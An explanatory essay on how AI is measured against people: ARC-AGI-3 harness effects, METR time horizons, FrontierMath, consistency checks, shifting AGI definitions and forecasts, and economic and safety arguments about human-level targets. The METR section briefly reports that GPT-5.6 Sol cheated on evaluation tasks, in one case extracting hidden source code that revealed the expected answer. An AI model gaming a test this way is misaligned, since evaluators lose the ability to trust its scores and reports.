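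Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels. A system matches it on the first two levels, needs 20 actions on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. These are results on the private games with the foundation's standard setup:

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
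| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes its moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

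The harness behind Astra's 99.9% likewise preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points above Astra's best result with the standard harness. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from memory between moves, not from harder thinking about each one.

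Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, while the other shows what a model can do with features its developer built for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark. That seems the right line, since a human tester also remembers what they were thinking one move ago. But TNW rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the harnesses differ as well as the models.

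The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. The human baseline for a level also excludes everyone who failed it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48%, so "human-level" could mean 48% for a typical tester or 100% for a person who succeeds. OpenAI has an interest in the lower figure, and its experiment used the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

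The baseline has changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers, a stricter standard than the median. At that time, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. In the April version of the foundation's report, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. The foundation may also have rerun the models, so the new baseline may not explain the whole change. Differences this small hardly matter, but a similar revision could matter a great deal near the top of the scale.

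ARC-AGI-3 shows little about how far a system exceeds people, because its formula caps the score for each level. A system that needed a tenth of the human actions would score the same as one that needed half. With the better harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation chose the cap so that a two-action exploit on a 20-action level wouldn't distort the average. But it also estimates the fewest actions that could solve a game once the player understands it, and comparing systems with that number would extend the scale past the human median.

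ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions but not computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Unlike Chollet's own measure of intelligence, the benchmark doesn't count prior knowledge either. The foundation limits its effect by keeping games private, but developers can still train on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, an independent private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Familiarity with the genre may explain some of its improvement on ARC-AGI-3.

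Researchers also disagree about which ability the scores reflect. The foundation intended to test reasoning, not perception. It argues that perception wasn't the obstacle because a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from zero to 97.1%. But the harness let the model run its own code on past frames, and that code may have handled some of the perception. On another game, the score stayed at zero. In November 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argued that perception, not planning, determines results on the benchmark. People see a coloured picture, while the model receives the same frame as text, so people and the model could succeed or fail for different reasons.

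### METR's hours of human work

METR measures systems in hours of human work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the procedure for its 228 tasks, most of them in software:

1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time.
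2. Each AI system attempts each task repeatedly, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve of the system's success rate against human time. The time at which the curve passes 50% is the system's time horizon.

GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes, which means it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes. The measure doesn't depend on how long GPT-4 itself takes.

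In METR's original version, the curve for a system with success rate *p* on tasks of human time *t* is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

so each doubling of task length lowers the left side by β. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Suppose a strong system succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks, and there are no longer ones. The left side is then about 1.39, and the horizon lies wherever it reaches zero. If β is 1, that happens at about 21 hours, and if β is 0.6, at about 40 hours. Only longer tasks could show which figure is right.

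METR reported in February 2026 that the tasks in its original time-horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. On its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours in May 2026.

Small decisions about measurement now have large effects on the results. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, which lowered the estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut the estimates for recent systems by up to 20% but affected older ones less. In June, METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether attempts that involved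 cheating were counted as successes, counted as failures or excluded. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and some attempts will fail. Even in the existing set, 29% of tasks have no valid measured time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. As with ARC-AGI-3, the measured times come only from people who succeeded.

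The time a task takes people also isn't a uniform measure of how hard it is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress, though Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

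METR updated the measure in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds some open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but systems were weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

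Those results address an old complaint about the chart, that it only covers tasks a program can mark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, that horizons on real research work are far shorter than benchmarks imply. But judgement tasks again depend on human approval, so a model might get a low mark for designing a better evaluation if METR's staff couldn't recognise that it was better.

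A more basic limit is that a task nobody can do has no human completion time, and adding more tasks or engineers won't change that. METR can, at least in principle, measure a system that reliably does tasks that take a person a month, but solving a problem that no person can solve would not raise the system's score in hours.

Directly measuring results makes it possible to track improvement even after a system surpasses people. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used five difficult tasks, including a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which competitors train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can. The human record is a useful comparison, but a system can keep lowering the time after beating it.

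### Mathematics with and without known answers

A mathematical answer is correct no matter who finds it, so a test doesn't need a human baseline to be difficult. Tier 4 of Epoch's FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems with known answers. When it opened in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). About 14 months later, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

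Human knowledge limits what even a set this hard can measure, because somebody had to know each answer to mark it. A perfect score means matching the combined knowledge of the specialists who wrote the problems, which is more than any one mathematician could be expected to do. The set can't be used to compare two systems that both surpass that level.

Writing and checking such problems is at the edge of what people can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. With that many errors, a system could lose points for correct answers, and the strongest systems would be the most likely to do so because they would make few real mistakes.

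The FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems. Because no human has solved them, the human score is zero, and any valid solution takes a system past what mathematicians have published on that problem. Someone still has to verify each solution, by reading the proof or running it through a proof-checking program. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so people have some chance of marking work they couldn't have done.

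Open problems can show that a system has gone beyond existing knowledge, but they are a poor measure of how far. Experts may have failed to solve one problem for decades, while another may be open only because few people have tried it, so a score of 10 out of 68 is hard to interpret. Some problems may be impossible for anyone to solve, in which case the highest possible score is unknown.

### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

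Many important questions have neither a known answer nor a proof to check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggest looking for answers that can't all be right. They tried this on chess positions, forecasts and legal decisions, and found contradictions in each:

- A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent.
- GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would move back and forth over the years, although a record can only improve.
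- An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's record.

A person can see what is wrong in each case without being a grandmaster, a forecaster or a judge. The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. If an engine estimates White's chance of winning at 70% in one position and 40% in an equivalent one, at least one estimate must be wrong by 15 percentage points or more, because the true chance is the same in both. This holds even if nobody knows which estimate is wrong.

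Consistency is much weaker evidence of success than inconsistency is of failure. For example, an engine that called every position equal would pass the chess check. The checks also need rules that people understand and trust, and a very capable system may make mistakes that break none of those rules. Still, the method works on systems stronger than their examiners and needs no human score.

### Two kinds of anthropocentric bias

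Even a good test's results need interpretation. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish ability from performance, which can fall short for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, a student who knows the subject may fail an exam because of nerves. They think researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without real understanding, but rarely consider that it might fail despite having the ability.

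*Auxiliary oversight* is the mistake of taking failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else caused the failure. One proposed example is a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

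The obstacle can also be a shortage of computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps its top choice was "jars", but after more steps it was the correct answer, "glow sticks". The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness may have caused a similar problem for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model without access to its earlier reasoning may fail at a puzzle it could otherwise solve.

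Without limits, this defence could excuse almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. Both conditions can be hard to apply. Language models do worse at letter analogies when researchers shuffle the alphabet, and Webb and colleagues attribute this to the need to count positions, which models do badly without tools. Lewis and Mitchell take the same result as evidence that models lack general skill at analogies. The two groups disagree about whether counting is part of the skill or an obstacle to it.

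The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to dismiss a machine's success because it used a different method from a person's. Suppose a network adds numbers by an unfamiliar method. Whether it can add depends on how well the method generalises, which evaluators can check by giving it sums it hasn't seen. It is reasonable to deny that the network can add if it has memorised a table of sums and fails on new ones, but not if its method works for any numbers and is merely strange.

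Millière and Rathkopf agree that people are the natural starting point, as the only undisputed example of thinking with language. But they treat human abilities as a guide to what to look for, and say a system can have an ability without sharing every feature of the human version. This seems right for evaluation, and it still allows comparison with human data.

### Uneven ability and the claim of general intelligence

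In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their argument allows for uneven ability. A physicist who can't cook still counts as generally intelligent, so gaps in a machine's abilities shouldn't disqualify it either.

Critics can answer that the gaps in machines' abilities are different in kind from those in people's. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person who could solve research problems in mathematics could almost certainly learn ordinary office work and remember it the next day. The same inference is unsafe for a machine. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

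GPT-6 Astra is a newer example. It reached the ceiling of FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 9.6% on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best system, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% and that every model scored zero in law. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

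How much this counts against Chen and colleagues depends on how one combines scores from different areas. A system that does better than 95% of adults in three areas and better than 10% in a fourth has an average percentile of about 74, which seems comfortably human-level, but its lowest is 10. Chen and colleagues' argument is strong against anyone who demands excellence in every area, but weaker against someone who asks only for a modest minimum in each, which most people meet in ordinary life.

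Astra's developers and examiners drew different conclusions from its results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people may look back on Astra as the model that created AGI. ARC Prize celebrated the result but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

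### What a human baseline is still good for

A human baseline can't measure how far ahead of people a machine is, but it is still the simplest way to check that a test is fair. The ARC Prize Foundation sent a game back to its developer if fewer than two of the ten testers could finish it, and watched recordings to see where people got stuck. Without that step, a low score might have meant only that the game was confusing.

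Comparing a system with people also helps them decide what to do with it. An employer deciding whether to hand a task to a system needs to know how it compares with whoever does the task now, including its cost and the kinds of mistakes it makes. The relevant baseline is the employer's own staff with their usual tools, which may be a very different standard from ten strangers in a testing centre. METR's measurements in hours are popular for a similar reason, since most people have some idea of what a day's work involves but don't know what a system scoring 150 on Epoch's index could do for them.

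Scores on GDPx are hard to interpret because Tamindir reports no score for human professionals with the same eight-hour limit. A zero for every model on the law tasks reveals a serious weakness if competent lawyers would pass most of them, but the tasks may be at fault if the lawyers would also get zero. The tasks were written by fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and have a commercial interest in finding work that models can't yet do.

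## How the definition changes forecasts

Published forecasts of when AI will match people use several different standards. In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from volunteers, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, got a date of 2042 from answers it collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, said 2050.

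| Forecast | What has to exist | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes four tests a typical college-educated person could pass | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI system | One system that passes a harder set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2042 |
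| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists the four tests for the earliest date. The system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, score 90% at working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play. In the harder question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies, judges have two hours and can exchange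 text, images and audio with the system.

The 2050 date is not directly comparable with the others because this median assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional forecast's 50% point, 2050, and its 75% point, 2065, so the comparable date is about 2057. This figure is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

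It's unclear which of the last two definitions is harder to meet. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person, but it requires a single product that beats very good professionals, and a panel must agree that the product exists. AI Impacts' definition allows a collection of specialised machines that nobody has put on sale, but they must do everything, including plumbing and surgery, for less than people charge. The AI Impacts definition sounds harder to meet overall, yet its respondents gave the earlier date.

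### What wording does by itself

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which random subsets of researchers answered different questions. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task gave 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave 2116.

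The two questions describe almost the same event, since it is hard to see what jobs people would still have once machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Even so, the gap between the forecasts was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and still 56 years in 2024, when the date for occupations was 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that before giving that date, the people asked about occupations had to make predictions for four jobs, including surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases first could plausibly lead people to predict a later date. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest task before asking them about all tasks.

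*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as a framing effect but misdescribes the earlier milestone as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a far lower standard than the one respondents saw. A long delay between most professions and all of them would be much less surprising.

Some of the 2023 answers also conflict with each other. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports. That would be 2050, three years after machines had supposedly surpassed people at every task. (Strictly, a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve these problems.)

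The format of a question can change the forecast date even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the chance of a milestone by certain years, and the other half for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first format and 17 years away with the second. That 17-year difference is larger than the gap between AI Impacts' date of 2042 and either of the Forecasting Research Institute's dates.

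Small changes to a threshold can matter just as much. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave even odds that within 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid for, but thought 99% would take 50 years. An easier definition doesn't always bring an earlier date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers predicted 2060 for almost all economically relevant tasks. Three years earlier, a similar group had predicted 2058 for the stricter standard of every task.

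### Who answers, and when

Using the same definition in the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts said 2050 and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. The groups differed more on when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

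Forecasts also depend on which experts are surveyed. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading conferences and in one leading journal. Portfolio reports that this method probably reaches too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. A survey with more company researchers might therefore have produced an earlier date than 2042.

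Opinions also change quickly. AI Impacts' date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Its respondents gave the 2042 date about 16 months before the Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey, so they might well give an earlier date now.

Forecasters would still disagree a good deal even if they all used the same definition. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all their questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a wider gap than the one between the earliest and latest dates in the table.

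People can even disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* attributes the first group's answer to disagreement over what AGI means. Since Cybernews gave all the respondents a definition, they probably disagreed about how wide a "wide range" has to be, or about what current systems can do.

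The two Metaculus dates come closest to isolating the effect of the definition, because they come from the same site in the same month. They are about four years apart, and the harder tests probably account for most of that gap. The other dates differ in definition, respondents, timing and question format. Separating these effects would require asking the same people about all four definitions in the same format.

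### Whether progress stops at the human level

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Human ability also varies widely. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people who require AGI to do anything a human can do are asking for a genius, and then treat the lack of such a machine as proof that machines are far from the human level. One commenter replies that the interesting and dangerous things people do are mostly beyond the average person, so a definition that includes the average person misses what matters. Another suggests a compromise, in which the standard is the median person after a month of training in the task.

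The effect of this choice on a forecast date depends on how fast machines cross the range of human ability. In chess, that took about four decades, from programs that played complete games badly in the late 1950s to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, the best systems went from a score already beyond almost everyone to nearly full marks in only about 14 months. A forecaster who confused an average player with a champion would have been wrong by decades in chess, but in mathematics the difference between a strong specialist and all the specialists together was little more than a year.

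Neither kind of program stopped improving when it reached the level of the best people, and few forecasters seem to expect a general system to stop there permanently. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence, and the median answers were 10% and 60%. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gives 42.2 months from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. That is a much faster transition from a much lower starting point, so the survey respondents and the Metaculus forecasters must either expect very different rates of progress or mean different things by superintelligence.

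### Forecasting an effect or one ability

Some forecasters define their target by AI's effect on the world instead of by human-level ability. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A model by Epoch AI gave a median date of 2036 for it, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The model extrapolates past trends, and its output isn't the overall view of Epoch's staff. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the same term for forecasts about the share of human tasks that AI can automate, so the label isn't a reliable guide to what is being forecast.

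The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture. But the same survey implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). So experts seem to think AI could change the world that much without meeting the panel's definition of AGI. The comparison is loose, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians.

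Effects also have drawbacks as a target, because they depend on laws, prices and what people choose to do with a system, and it may take decades to agree that a technology was as important as agriculture. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that tied effects to something easier to observe by asking 18 forecasters what would follow from several hypothetical situations.

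The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from one ability. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple way to estimate its arrival. Let *u* be the number of times faster that AI makes the company's engineers, and assume that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. The time left is then

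$$t = d \, \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_{now}-1}\right)$$

where *d* is the doubling time and *u* with the subscript *AC* is the speed-up that an automated coder would provide. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and ends around May 2028.

Raising the target from 20 to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. If the present speed-up is really 1.2, near the top of the range in a METR study, the wait grows to about 33 months. The definition affects this forecast less than the measurements do, provided that the steady trend continues. The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

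### A mathematician that can't do the laundry

A single date for "human level" assumes that a system's abilities arrive at about the same time. Suppose instead that a system proves theorems better than any mathematician, writes software well enough to count as an automated coder, and does other desk work about as well as an average professional. When it controls a household robot, it breaks dishes and takes an hour to fold a basket of laundry. A good interrogator can expose it as a machine within two hours, and nobody has tested it on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

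| Definition | Does the system meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Not yet | Nobody has shown that it can learn the video game |
| General AI system (Metaculus) | No | It fails the two-hour Turing test |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | No | People are better at housework |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | It is average at most desk jobs, not at the 90th percentile |
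| AGI (Cybernews) | Probably | It does a wide range of intellectual work as well as trained people |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | Yes | The company would rather lose its human engineers |
| Transformative AI | Perhaps | It depends on what people do with the mathematics and software |

If the system's developers raised all its desk work to the 90th percentile at a reasonable price, the panel could declare it AGI even if it still broke dishes. It would not qualify as high-level machine intelligence until it had a better robot. This reverses the order in the survey, which dates high-level machine intelligence to 2042 and AGI to 2050.

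When a definition requires several abilities, its forecast date depends on the last one to arrive, which may be one that no developer has much reason to work on. A system's failure to qualify as weakly general AI is therefore weak evidence about how useful it is. The requirement for several abilities may have delayed Metaculus' forecast. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market, opened when Metaculus' date was October 2025, and one person bet against it because the definition required a single unified system and included a video game. By July 2026, Metaculus' date had moved to August 2028, although AI had improved greatly at language and mathematics.

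A fairer forecast for such a system would give separate dates for mathematics, programming, other desk work and housework. AI Impacts already does some of this by asking about 39 tasks, from fine-tuning a language model to folding laundry. But people planning a pension scheme or a school curriculum may want one date, and comparisons with people are easy to understand, as when METR measures the length of tasks in hours of human work.

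Human-level milestones are also practical for surveys, because economists, superforecasters and members of the public can all answer the same question. Keeping the question unchanged for years makes the answers comparable over time. AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one, and a new definition can't be the cause. Some of that change may come from differences in who took part, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four publication venues they added in 2023 held similar views to those from the original two. Being able to compare answers in this way is a good reason to keep asking about human-level AI and to take the change in the answers more seriously than any single date.

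## Economic and safety arguments over the choice of target

In surveys, forecasters are asked when machines will match people, but not whether that is worth aiming for. If a human target holds machines back, people may miss out on machine abilities they need, but they may also avoid some harm.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that building machines to match people is a poor goal even when it succeeds. He calls such machines human-like, but his argument depends on which tasks they do, so it applies equally to a machine that does a cashier's job in a way no cashier would.

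A machine that does what a worker already does is a substitute for that worker. The employer can use the machine instead, so the worker has less power to bargain for higher pay, and more of the gains go to the machine's owner. A machine that lets a worker do something new is a complement. Employers pay much more for someone who can move earth with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but so many more people flew that airlines hired more pilots.

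Substitution becomes a trap when it spreads through the whole economy. Most economically valuable knowledge used to be in people's heads, where nobody else could own it, but a few companies can own the machines that now hold it. A government could share out the income of a fully automated economy, but people whose work was no longer needed would have little power to stop a later government from taking their share.

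Brynjolfsson shows what else such an economy would lack by imagining that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. His machines herd sheep, make pots, weave tunics, repair carts and bleed the sick. If a town used to spend 2,000 hours a year making 1,000 pots and now spends 20 hours supervising the machines, its output per hour of labour rises from half a pot to 50, but it still has only 1,000 pots. It could make more, but it would soon run out of uses for them. The Greeks would have plenty of leisure but still no antibiotics. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value created since then came from goods that not even ancient kings had.

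The bloodletting machine is the most telling item on his list, because it would have scored perfectly in a comparison with the best physicians of its day without making its patients any healthier.

But the thought experiment automates a list of jobs and leaves out the ability to think of new ones. The Greeks also invented things, and machines that matched them at inventing could eventually have discovered antibiotics, as could the Greeks themselves once they were free from work. The example is therefore a good argument against treating Nilsson's employment test as a final goal, because that test counts only existing jobs, but a much weaker argument against building machines that learn and invent as well as people do.

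Aiming beyond human ability doesn't avoid the trap either. A loom that weaves a hundred times faster than any person still replaces the weaver. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of putting robots at the tills, but online ordering also removes the need for a cashier. He concedes in a note that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice. Partly for that reason, he prefers broad measures such as training and tax changes to rules about particular technologies. In 2021, the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, a gap that favours machines over workers.

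He also thinks a human target misdirects researchers. He argues that it is often easier to build a machine that does something new at a superhuman level than one that comforts a baby as well as an ordinary person. His examples include machines that detect X-rays and etch millions of transistors onto silicon. These examples support his point about difficulty, but they also show that engineers pursued such abilities anyway, as they did with lidar.

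Tests suggest that AI still can't replace most workers. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues earlier examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence*, a newsletter from about late 2025, reports that the best AI agent could automate 2.5% of the remote-work projects in the Remote Labor Index. Low scores on GDPx a year later suggest that long professional tasks are still hard for AI.

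These figures don't show what happens to jobs. If AI does half the work of ten people, their employer can keep five, or keep all ten and do twice as much. The choice depends largely on whether customers want more, as they did with air travel. AI research currently looks like a case of extension. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that models already speed up the work of building their successors but can't yet do it without people. The leading companies are trying to automate that work.

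Brynjolfsson's warning would be much weaker if wages rose in occupations where AI had taken over most of the tasks. It would also be weaker if someone designed a way to share the income that people could defend even without economic power.

### A limit on range

People who worry about safety see a benefit in holding some systems back. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

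The statement defines what it would ban by comparison with humans. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. Only the press release's wording would ban a system that significantly outperformed everyone on 60% of cognitive tasks.

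Either way, the ban covers only broad systems. Several signatories want powerful tools for specific problems in medicine and energy. Such tools could be far better than people at what they do, and so could harmful ones. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, fears that AI will help someone design a virus that kills most of humanity. A program that could design such a virus better than any biologist but do nothing else would not count as superintelligence.

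The press release also includes a US poll, in which 5% supported the present unregulated development and 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is a clear majority for the first of the statement's two conditions. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the poll to show that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, which goes further than the findings.

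### A limit on autonomy

Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* building systems that exceed people but stay under their control. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman wants systems that mostly specialise in one field and have limited freedom to act on their own. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour specialised systems, but because they expect them to perform better.

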